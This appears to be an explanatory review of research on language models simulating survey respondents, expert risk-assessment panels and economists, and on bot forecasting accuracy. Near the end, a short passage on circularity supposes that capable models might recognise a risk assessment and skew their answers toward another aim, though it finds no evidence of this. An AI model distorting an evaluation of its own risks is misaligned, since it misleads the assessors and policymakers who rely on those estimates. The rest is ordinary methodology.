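Simulated answers can also vary about as much as people's answers, but for different reasons. By a rough calculation from the same study, Gemini's answers had about 94% of the real standard deviation, and GPT-5-mini's about 80%. But the descriptions accounted for around 70% of the variance in both models' answers, compared with 19% for people. The models exaggerated the differences between kinds of people and removed most of the differences among people of the same kind.

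Rillo found a similar imbalance over time. Stable differences between people, with some consistently forecasting higher than others, explained about half of the variation in forecasts in the real household survey and 3% to 6% among simulated respondents. Changes from month to month explained 2% to 3% of the variation in the real survey and 37% to 64% among simulated respondents. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B, a small model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If forecasts about AI behave like forecasts of inflation, a simulated version of a repeated panel such as LEAP would show everyone changing their minds together, whereas many real panelists would stay optimistic or pessimistic throughout.

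### Subgroups

Simulated differences between groups can be too small or too large. In the household survey, men expected inflation to be 2.1 percentage points lower than women did, but the gap was 0.2 points among Rillo's simulated respondents. Real respondents with a college education gave forecasts 3.6 points lower than the least educated group did, a difference that was absent from the simulation.

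On musical taste, by contrast, simulation mostly exaggerated differences between groups. The simulated answers were closer to stereotypes about who likes what than to the survey. Real women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, other things being equal, and Ma and colleagues estimate that simulation widened the gap by another 45 points. Simulation also strongly linked income to liking classical music, though the two were barely related among real respondents. Real women liked country music somewhat more than men did, but simulation nearly erased that difference.

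Researchers also can't easily predict which groups a model will simulate badly. Many people expect models to simulate minorities and poorer people worst, because less of the training text comes from them. Lam and colleagues cite an earlier study in Singapore that fits this pattern. Simulation there worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less well for Malays aged 35 to 44. But in the American music survey, the match was slightly worse for richer, better-educated and white respondents.

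Whether a subgroup comparison works at all can depend on what the prompt includes. Suchecki and Florès describe another study of the European survey, which compared simulated and real averages across countries. The typical correlation was −0.03 when the description left out the country's name and 0.52 when it included the name.

### Relations between answers

Surveys also show which opinions go together. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly answers to each pair of questions were related among real respondents and among simulated ones, then correlated the two sets of results. The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.42 for opinions on immigration and between 0.57 and 0.69 for moral questions. For samples redrawn from the real respondents, the correlation was almost exactly 1.

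Ma and colleagues found almost no agreement between the simulated and real relationships among music genres, with a correlation of 0.06 across 136 pairs of genres. The average strength of the relationships was nearly the same, at 0.25 in the simulation and 0.26 in the survey, so comparing only the averages would have missed the failure. Someone who used such data to study whether fear of AI goes with short timelines or with distrust of companies could find a strong pattern that does not exist among people.

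Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared simulated and real respondents on their full sets of answers rather than on pairs of questions. They used 100 questions from each of two American surveys, one on values and one on elections. For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measured the distance between them. Their score is the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a simulated match, divided by the distance within which 95% had a match among the other real respondents. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would.

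Real samples scored 1.00, and six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Kumagae and Kaneko also built artificial respondents by drawing each answer separately from the real percentages. This method matches the percentages for each question but ignores how one person's answers fit together, so it can produce someone who calls religion the most important thing in life and never prays. These respondents still scored better than any of the models, with 1.16 on the values survey and 1.25 on the election survey. A statistical method that also reproduced the relations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09 on the same surveys.

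The statistical methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. When they adjusted the models' answers to give the correct percentages for each question, the models' scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.23, better than the jumbled respondents but still worse than the method that used pairs.

The match improved only slowly as samples grew. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, the three models tested at that size still scored above 1 on the values survey, and the trend suggested they would need at least 500,000 to bring the score down to 1. More capable models did about as well as the jumbled respondents on the election survey. No model did as well as the method that used pairs.

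### Individual people

In the Taiwanese study, Ku and colleagues gave each model a real person's answers to 28 questions and had it predict that person's answers to 14 others. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, predicted the exact answer 52.1% of the time. The random forest, which had learned from about 960 other people's answers to the same questions, reached 58.3%. The model did well to come within about 6 points of that without any such examples. But giving everyone the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time, so the model's inferences about individuals added only 5.5 points.

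Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The three models averaged 67% on which party respondents thought would do most for welfare, slightly better than the random forest, but only 23% on where respondents stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. The second question had an 11-point scale, which makes an exact match harder, but the random forest still reached 56%. There is little support for the explanation that safety training made the models cautious about a sensitive topic, because when Ku and colleagues removed the models' tendency to refuse, one model improved on the question and another got worse.

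Correlations can be compared across questions with different numbers of answer options. In the European study, simulated answers correlated with the answers of the people they stood for at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. They correlated more strongly, at 0.59 and 0.55, with the typical answer for people of the same description, as estimated from the real data. Real people's answers correlated with that typical answer at only 0.44. The models were therefore simulating a typical member of each group, which can produce good averages but gives little information about any particular person.

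Models may match people more closely when given more information about them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that interviewed 1,000 people at length and gave the interviews to a model. The model predicted their answers to a general social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced those answers two weeks later. People's own consistency is the right standard, because a model can't be expected to predict their answers better than they can repeat them. But the 85% figure is based on exact matches, which are easier to get when most people answer alike. According to Suchecki and Florès, a set of 19 studies that also used detailed information about each person found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between simulated and real answers.

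### When simulated answers can save interviews

Researchers often justify silicon sampling by comparing a model's answers with an existing survey, then trusting the model on new questions. Hullman and colleagues argue that such checks, however many are done, cannot rule out a systematic error on the new question. They cite an attempt to reproduce 156 experiments in which models found up to 81% of the main effects that people had shown, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

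A safer approach is to ask some people the new question and use their answers to correct the model's. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposes it for social science, treating human answers as the standard and model answers as extra information that may or may not help.

Suppose a researcher can interview 100 people and wants the average answer in the population they came from. The model predicts the answers of those 100 people from their descriptions. It also predicts the answers of a much larger group from the same population whom nobody has interviewed. The estimate is then:

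estimate = average of the 100 human answers + λ × (model's average for the large group − model's average for the 100)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the model gets. Suppose the 100 people give an average extinction risk of 12%, while the model's average is 9% for those same people and 8% for the large group. The model is about three points too low, but this error affects both of its averages, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining one-point difference suggests that the 100 people are slightly more worried than the population. With λ set to 1, the estimate falls from 12% to 11%.

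How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for the same people. Write σ for the standard deviation of the human answers and s for that of the model's. If the model answers for an unlimited number of people, its average for the large group has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is:

(σ² − 2λrσs + λ²s²) / 100

The variance is smallest when λ = rσ/s, where it equals σ²(1 − r²)/100. Without the model, it would be σ²/100. Using the model therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − r², so 100 people give as precise an estimate as 100/(1 − r²) people would without it.

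With r = 0.3, 100 people count as 100/0.91, or about 110. With r = 0.7, they count as 100/0.51, or about 196. The benefit grows slowly at first because the correlation is squared, and the effective sample size doesn't double until r reaches about 0.71. At the correlations Suchecki and Florès measured, 100 people would count as 107 to 109.

The choice of λ matters most when the model predicts people's answers poorly. If r is 0.3, the model's answers vary as much as people's, and the researcher sets λ to 1, the 100 people give only as much precision as about 71 would without the model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this problem by estimating the best λ from the data. If the predictions are useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate becomes roughly the ordinary average of the human answers, so the researcher loses essentially nothing.

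The number of model answers also matters. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for yes-or-no answers when that number is limited. By this formula, with r = 0.7, 100 interviews would be worth about 180 if the model also predicted answers for 1,000 further people, and about 132 if it predicted them for only 100.

A model can be useful here even if its averages are wrong and its answers vary too little, because neither fault changes r, and λ can adjust for the narrow spread. But a model that gives everyone the same answer, as GPT-5.4 did on some of the Singapore questions, adds nothing. The saving depends on telling individuals apart, which simulated respondents have done worst at.

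Gains on real surveys have been small so far. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, with census records describing more than three million other people. The best language models increased the effective sample size by 2.6% for health questions and 2.8% for opinion questions. Statistical models trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys increased it by 12.2% and 7.5%. Hullman and colleagues report somewhat better results from other studies. In one, adding 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 people's decisions about moral dilemmas gave an effective sample size of at most 11,275. In another, the gain reached 14%.

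Language models have an advantage when a question is new, because there are no earlier answers to train a statistical model on. Many questions about AI are new. Wei and Zhu found that GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. A 10% gain may not justify the extra work on a survey of 100 people, where it saves only ten interviews, but it saves a thousand on a survey of 10,000.

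For the AI Impacts survey, a correlation of 0.3 would make an estimate from the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question as precise as one from at most about 1,450 answers. That figure applies to the mean. For a median, the gain depends on how well the model predicts whether each person's answer lies above or below the median. The method also assumes that the people who answered are a random sample of the population and that the model was not trained on their answers. If the researchers who replied differed from the many who did not in ways their descriptions do not capture, the corrected estimate would be as biased as the original but have a narrower margin of error.

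## Language models in the role of experts

Simulated experts are more tempting than simulated voters because real experts are harder to recruit. Pollsters can pay an online panel for answers from another thousand members of the public, but risk assessors may not find ten more specialists in both AI and computer security, however much they offer to pay. Assessors have already used simulated experts to estimate risks from AI.

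### Why risk assessors want simulated experts

A quantitative risk assessment splits a possible harm into parts, such as how often people attempt something, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. Assessors estimate each part and combine the estimates into a total. This structure is called a risk model. When assessors have no data for a part, they ask experts.

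A quantitative risk model can require many expert estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. For one of them, human experts estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, in two rounds. Each round required 50 best guesses per expert, each with a range, a confidence level and written reasons. SaferAI, the research organisation that led the study, approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. According to the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

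Some projects do recruit widely. Saeri (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from around the world. But Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round study usually takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. When they repeated SaferAI's exercise with simulated experts, each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

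At that price, an assessor can repeat a study whenever the evidence changes, while few human panels would reconvene for each update. Lorenz and Fritz also simulated a 2019 panel on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. When they added observations made after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

### How a simulated Delphi study runs

Lorenz and Fritz's version uses language models in every role. The assessor writes a briefing with the question, the evidence and the assumptions, and describes five experts. For the security questions, the experts included a network defence specialist, an analyst of attackers' behaviour and a compliance officer. The model receives the briefing once with each description, and each time returns an estimate, a range and written reasons.

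Another instance of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values without naming who made them. Each simulated expert receives the summary and either revises its estimate or keeps it. In symbols, expert j's estimate in round r is

estimate(j, r) = M(Q, E, role j, F from round r − 1)

where M is the language model, Q the question, E the evidence and F the mediator's summary, which is empty in the first round. The assessor then pools the last round, using the mean for most quantities and the median where a few very high estimates would distort the mean.

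SaferAI used a simpler procedure. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five detailed expert profiles and led it through a series of reasoning steps for each estimate. They dropped the exchange of reasons because, in early trials, a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates. The human experts had a second round, after an online workshop in which superforecasters questioned their reasoning, so the two panels differed in procedure as well as in who answered.

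Exchanging reasons can even make estimates worse. One question in the SaferAI exercise asked for the average ransom that victims pay. The briefing gave a typical payment of $550,000 and said that only 30% of victims pay. The human experts started from $550,000. In each of Lorenz and Fritz's two simulated panels, four of the five experts multiplied the figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth expert in the Claude panel read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert was much higher, this expert cut its estimate to $275,000, giving as its reason that it was an outlier.

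In the GPT-5.1 panel, the simulated expert in the same position kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had understood the question differently. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and asked it again. Every simulated expert's initial estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. Human panels can also misread a question, but asking them a reworded version is much harder.

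### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues compared estimates from people and simulated experts on one of the nine risk models. For factors that were probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The simulated experts also estimated a much smaller increase in total risk from AI, and the difference could exceed a factor of ten.

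The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because both panels received the same starting value for each factor and estimated how far AI would change it. Suppose an attack step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, and people raise this to 70% while simulated experts raise it to 66%. The two probabilities differ by about 6%, but the estimated effects of AI, 10 points and 6 points, differ by 40%. Probabilities also cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far any two answers can diverge.

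The simulated experts disagreed less among themselves than the human experts did, a pattern common in simulated surveys and known as variance collapse. As AI capability rose, the human experts' combined estimate of total risk developed a longer tail of very high values, which makes sense because nobody has yet observed attackers with such capable AI. The simulated estimates showed no such increase in uncertainty as the question became harder.

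The simulated experts' estimates of total risk also sometimes fell as capability rose. Murray and colleagues defined each level of capability by the hardest benchmark task that an AI could complete, and told the model that the AI could also do every easier task. Total risk should therefore never fall from one level to the next. The model may have reacted to how relevant a particular task seemed to the attack, or the ranking of tasks by difficulty may have been wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give estimates that rose with capability.

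The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently without considering that value, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. Nine volunteers are also a small sample, and there is no record of the right answers. The comparison shows how the two panels differed, but the lower estimate of total risk could still be the better one. According to the companion paper, the simulated experts were more doubtful that an AI's success at security puzzles would carry over to real attacks, and that doubt is reasonable.

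### How modest gaps multiply

A risk model multiplies its factors, so gaps between simulated experts' estimates and people's also multiply when they are in the same direction. In this invented example, the simulated experts' estimates are 40% lower than people's for three quantities and 6% lower for one probability.

| Factor | Human experts | Simulated experts | Simulated as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
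| Attackers | 30 | 18 | 0.60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 9.4% | 0.94 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $300,000 | 0.60 |
| Expected damage per year | $600 million | $122 million | 0.20 |

No factor differs by more than 40%, but the totals differ by a factor of five. If all three quantities were 70% lower, the totals would differ by a factor of 37. Gaps in opposite directions would partly cancel out, so the average size of the gaps is a poor guide to the difference in the total unless their direction is also known.

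The probability of success is usually a product as well, because an attacker has to complete several steps. If the estimate for each of six steps is 6% too low, the estimate for overall success is 31% too low.

Narrow ranges can lower the total even when the best guesses agree. For quantities, Murray and colleagues fitted a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

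The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting data had, which can lower the mean even when the best guess stays the same. For example, if an expert's best guess is 10 attackers, a range from 5 to 60 gives a mean of 17.5, while a range from 8 to 13 gives a mean of 10.2, or 42% lower. This helps to explain an odd result in two of the nine risk models, where the simulated estimates implied that current AI would reduce the expected harm from attacks. In those cases, the language model also wrote in its reasons that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down.

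### The same questions with other language models

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise, and their results suggest that simulated experts do not always give low estimates. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's study. The final medians at the highest level of AI capability were as follows:

| Quantity | Starting value | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
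| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two medians gives rough estimates of 12,000 attempts per year for people, 8,370 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. The two language models differ by a factor of nearly 19, far more than GPT-5.1 differs from the people. Whether simulated experts appear to underestimate risk therefore depends on which model is used.

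The comparison also depends on whether it uses means or medians. In the first round, the human experts' mean for the number of attackers was 52, nearly twice GPT-5.1's 27. In the second round, the human median was 30 and GPT-5.1's was still 27. The human figure fell partly because the experts revised their answers and partly because the first figure was a mean and the second a median.

The written reasons did not explain why the models disagreed. Both panels mentioned the same limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different estimates. Across all the human and simulated answers, eleven types of argument accounted for only about 2% of the variation in estimates beyond what the panel and the question explained. An assessor who finds the reasons convincing has therefore learned little about whether the estimate is right.

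The assigned role affected estimates less than the choice of model. First estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the mediator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. Five simulated experts run on one model therefore provide something closer to one opinion than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models, because the final round makes a panel look more certain than it should.

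Human panels also differ from one another, so a simulated panel can match one well and another badly. In an earlier pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), two groups of experts estimated the chance that an attacker with AI help would succeed at one task. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the groups' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of the higher group's, and Claude Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points away.

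Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of simulated panels directly by having them estimate known values. They gave the panels the scores of several AI systems on a security benchmark and asked for the score of one more system. Across three benchmarks, estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, while guessing the average of the other systems was off by 12 to 20. But when the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the estimates correlated negatively with the real scores on two of the three benchmarks.

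The simulated experts did well when they had close comparisons and knew something about each case. Their estimates were close to those of human experts when the answer lay near a supplied starting value, but differed more in longer extrapolations. Human extinction has no comparable past cases and no agreed starting value, so good results on benchmark scores are weak support for a simulated panel's estimate of extinction risk.

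### Little agreement in a security survey

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) reached a much more negative conclusion in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The questions covered how the centres use AI, which tasks they have automated and what makes adopting AI difficult. Six language models, including GPT-4o and a small Llama model, then answered the same questions ten times in the role of each person.

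The models showed low agreement with the real experts and with each other. Even the same model in the same role gave answers that only partly overlapped from run to run. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that simulated experts can help test a questionnaire or suggest hypotheses but cannot replace people.

This result differs from SaferAI's partly because the two studies measured agreement differently. SaferAI compared the averages of two panels, and individual differences mostly cancel out in an average. Giarimpampa and colleagues compared each simulated person's answers with those of real people. The European survey of simulated respondents showed that models match a group's typical answer much better than they match the answers of any one member.

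Their measures for single answers also differ in strictness. Suppose a question has eight options, and an expert ticks A, B and C while the model ticks B, C and D. Under exact matching, the model scores 0. Jaccard similarity divides the number of options both ticked by the number that at least one ticked, which gives 2/4, or 0.5. Hamming similarity is the share of options on which the two agree, including those neither ticked, which gives 6/8, or 0.75.

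The reported scores are also hard to interpret because the paper describes its similarity scale as running from 0 to 1, but reports rescaling every measure in its charts to run from −1 to 1. Most similarities between models and people were zero, which means no agreement on the first scale and a middling result on the second. The paper's estimate of chance agreement on single-choice questions was also zero, although two people choosing at random among four options will agree a quarter of the time.

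The choice of measure mattered for whole groups as well. Giarimpampa and colleagues had the models reproduce the percentages from an earlier survey of 20 practitioners, and compared the results in two ways. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each set of percentages lies from the average of the two. The chi-square divergence is

χ² = sum over all options of (model's share − human share)² / human share

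Dividing by the human share gives errors on rare answers very heavy weight. Suppose people split 60%, 38% and 2% across three options, and a model gives 50%, 35% and 15%. If both measures are converted to scores where 1 is a perfect match, the model gets about 0.96 on the first and 0.54 on the second. In the real results, models also matched people closely on the first measure, but most matched them poorly on the second. For AI risk, the second, stricter measure may be more relevant, since the disagreement is often about how many experts hold an extreme view.

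But the measures don't explain the whole difference. The same study compared the models' answers with annual surveys of security centres from 2017 to 2025, and they matched poorly even on the more lenient measure. The models' answers also barely tracked year-to-year changes in practitioners' answers.

The difference between the questions probably matters more. SaferAI asked everyone about the same quantity and supplied a starting value. Giarimpampa and colleagues asked people about their own workplaces, and nobody could tell which tools a particular centre has bought from a job title, a sector and a team size. The six professionals often disagreed with one another for the same reason. The models in the security survey were also older or smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two results are therefore compatible. Neither sample is large enough to show what simulated experts can do in general,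 with nine experts in SaferAI's study and six in the security survey.

Everyone who estimates extinction risk is judging the same event, as with SaferAI's questions. But as in the workplace survey, no starting value keeps the answers close together, and much of the interest is in who disagrees with whom.

### Simulated economists and knowledge of later events

Economic forecasts allow a further test, because the true figures are published within months. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024) used language models to imitate a quarterly survey in which about forty economists forecast the American economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the survey, names most of the participants on its website, so the researchers could look up their education, employers and jobs and write a description of each one. They gave the models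 these descriptions, the economic data available at the time and the median forecasts from earlier surveys.

The simulated economists predicted economic growth and unemployment more accurately than the real ones in 63% to 81% of the surveys up to the end of 2023. This makes the simulation more useful for forecasting but less useful for measuring what economists expect, since its answers differ from theirs.

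The result also has a weakness, because the models' training text covers later events such as the 2008 financial crisis. To address this, Hansen and colleagues told the models to use only information available at the time, tested whether the models could recall the historical figures, and repeated the exercise for 2024, after the training data ended.

The instruction does little to stop a model from using later knowledge. Rillo found that a model told to answer as if it were June 2019 mentioned COVID-19. The recall test is better evidence that the models weren't relying on memory, since they struggled to reproduce past figures. But a model can fail to recall the exact growth rate for a quarter and still know that there was a deep recession.

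Only the 2024 forecasts avoid the problem, and they cover just four quarterly surveys. If simulated and real economists were equally good, the simulated ones would still win all four about one time in 16. Four surveys are too few to confirm the earlier success rate, especially in a year without a recession, when forecasting is easier.

Another of the study's results is evidence against simple recall of the outcomes. When Hansen and colleagues left out the economists' earlier median forecasts, the models' average error for economic growth rose by 53% to 757%. Leaving out the economic data raised it by 8% to 37%, and leaving out the personal descriptions raised it by 4% to 15%. A model that already had the outcomes in memory would not have relied so heavily on the earlier forecasts.

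Hansen and colleagues explain this dependence by assuming that each human forecaster combines public data with knowledge the data do not contain, and adds some individual error. The median of forty forecasts keeps much of the shared knowledge and removes some of the individual error, so it gives the model information that the data lack. On this account, simulated economists did well because real economists had answered the previous survey. Hansen and colleagues recommend using language models to assist human forecasters, not to replace them.

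Lorenz and Fritz checked for memorised answers more thoroughly. With a briefing, the errors of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 in predicting scores on one security benchmark fell from 18.9 and 13.4 points to 4.5 and 4.9. The errors were only slightly larger, at 5.3 and 6.7 points, on scores published after each model's training data ended, so memorisation explains little of the models' success on that task.

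The problem with simulated economists would be worse with simulated AI researchers. A model given the earlier survey medians of 5% for extinction risk would probably answer close to 5%. Researchers could check an economic forecast against the next quarter's figures, but they have no such check for extinction risk, so the agreement would show only that the model had used the number in its prompt.

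### The case for simulated experts and its conditions

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance at a workshop. Several of the paper's authors work at SaferAI, so they were partly judging a method their own organisation had tried. Participants considered three sources of estimates: subject specialists, skilled general forecasters and simulated experts. They rated subject specialists as the most valid source but noted that few people understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm. They were unsure whether general forecasters could handle such technical questions.

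Some participants distrusted simulated experts because the method is new and has little evidence behind it, but interest in testing it was strong. The paper sets conditions for using the method. Assessors should run simulated experts through a structured process such as a Delphi study, and combine their estimates with other methods and with oversight by human experts. Researchers should test the method separately for different kinds of risk, because a good result in cybersecurity, which has benchmarks and some records of past attacks, may not carry over to loss of control over AI, which has neither.

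The paper ranks comparing language models as a higher research priority than comparing prompts. Lorenz and Fritz's results support this ranking, since changing the model shifted the estimates about twice as much as changing the role.

A more serious problem raised in the paper is circularity, since a Claude model in SaferAI's study estimated how much harm people could do with systems like itself. More capable models may recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and answer in a way that serves another aim. The existing numbers show no consistent bias of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than the human experts, while Claude Opus 4.1, from the same developer, gave much higher ones. This is somewhat reassuring about deliberate distortion, but it also shows how much the answer depends on the model.

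Even accurate simulated estimates might not persuade policymakers, who are used to relying on human experts and can question them in person. Jackson and colleagues suggest that human oversight and published tests of accuracy would help.

How accurate the estimates need to be depends on their use. A regulator who sets a limit on acceptable risk needs a figure that is unlikely to be too low, and simulated experts with narrow ranges are badly suited to providing one. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using them for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Such comparisons are still valid if every total is too low by the same factor. However, the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fall when AI becomes more capable, and an assessor would need to fix that fault before relying on them even for rankings.

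## How accurate model forecasts are on questions that resolve

Unlike the simulated experts' estimates of cyber risk, forecasts in tournaments can be checked against known answers, because the questions usually resolve within months. By late 2026, teams of the best bots were about as accurate in these tournaments as a team of professional human forecasters. The published results do not show how bots perform on questions about AI in particular.

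### How forecasts are scored

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% and 70% to two events that happen, 40% to one that doesn't, and 20% to another that does. Her Brier score is the average squared gap between her forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.64, so her score is 0.225, and most of it comes from the 20% forecast. That is only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% every time.

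Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 from answering 70%, 0.25 from answering 50% and 0.30 from answering 100%. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rules of this kind, called proper scoring rules, discourage unjustified confidence.

A Brier score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were, since anyone can get close to 0 by predicting sunrises. Metaculus therefore compares forecasters who answered the same question. A peer score measures one forecaster against all the others. The scores on a question add up to zero, so 0 means average accuracy, and the site's community prediction has averaged 14.8. A head-to-head score compares only two forecasters or teams. For a yes-or-no question it is

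score = 100 × ln(probability A gave to what happened / probability B gave to what happened)

If bots give an event a 60% chance, professionals give it 70%, and it happens, the bots score −15. If it doesn't happen, the bots score +29, because they gave that outcome a 40% chance and the professionals gave it 30%.

The two kinds of score give very different results for small probabilities. For example, the superforecasters gave AI's gold-medal result at the mathematical olympiad a 2.3% chance, and the domain experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are similarly bad, at 0.95 and 0.84, but the superforecasters would score −132 against the experts in a head-to-head comparison. Most estimates of extinction risk are also small probabilities, so the choice of score would matter a great deal if anyone could score them.

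### What a fair test needs

The safest test uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Researchers often backtest instead, using questions that have already resolved, because the results come immediately. Xu and colleagues describe two ways answers can leak into a backtest. The model's training text may include the outcome, or its information about the question may date from after the supposed forecast.

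Telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows does not solve the problem. A Metaculus review of research on AI forecasting cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome.

Even a small amount of leaked information can make a system appear to beat superforecasters. The same review describes AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 in a backtest, slightly better than the superforecasters' median of 0.111. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. A forecaster only as good as the superforecasters could gain that whole advantage by learning the answers to 3% of the questions in advance. The system also forecast 64 questions live, but that sample was too small to distinguish its accuracy from that of market prices.

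In another backtest, on 177 Metaculus questions, a model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd scored 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had adjusted the model's probabilities afterwards to correct systematic over- or underconfidence, but had not adjusted the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd.

A fair test also has to hide the human forecasts from the bots, which might otherwise copy them. Both sides should answer the same questions, and enough of them that luck on a few doesn't decide the result. Even then, the human forecasters may have had help from language models. Metaculus notes that its professional forecasters use them, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

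### Bots against professional forecasters

In mid-2025, the best models appeared to forecast more accurately than the crowd but were still well behind superforecasters. Lu (2025) reported these results in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, after testing models on 464 Metaculus questions.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus tournament held from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Each question was open to the bots for 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions in a private tournament that the bots could not see. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots' 90 minutes came at the end of those three days, so the bots may have had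 slightly newer information.

Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer. Choosing them by the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky there. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and calculated head-to-head scores. The table shows the bot team's average score in each tournament that included professionals.

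| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

If the professionals gave 70% to an outcome that happened on a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 corresponds to a forecast of 57%, and a score of −1.25 to a forecast of 69%. The intervals for these two seasons are far apart, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement.

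The spring result does not show that the teams were equally good, because the interval is compatible with a modest lead for the professionals or a smaller one for the bots. The interval also implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question, so it would take more than 800 questions to clearly detect an average lead of 1.25 points. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

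The same calculation for the second quarter of 2025 gives a typical difference of about 42 points per question. The bots' forecasts had probably moved much closer to the professionals' by then, though the difference could also have shrunk because the questions were less contentious.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a score even closer to zero than the spring score. The interval in the table was calculated from the published p-value of 0.935 and is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result is no stronger evidence of parity. The difference between the two seasons' scores is well within what chance could produce.

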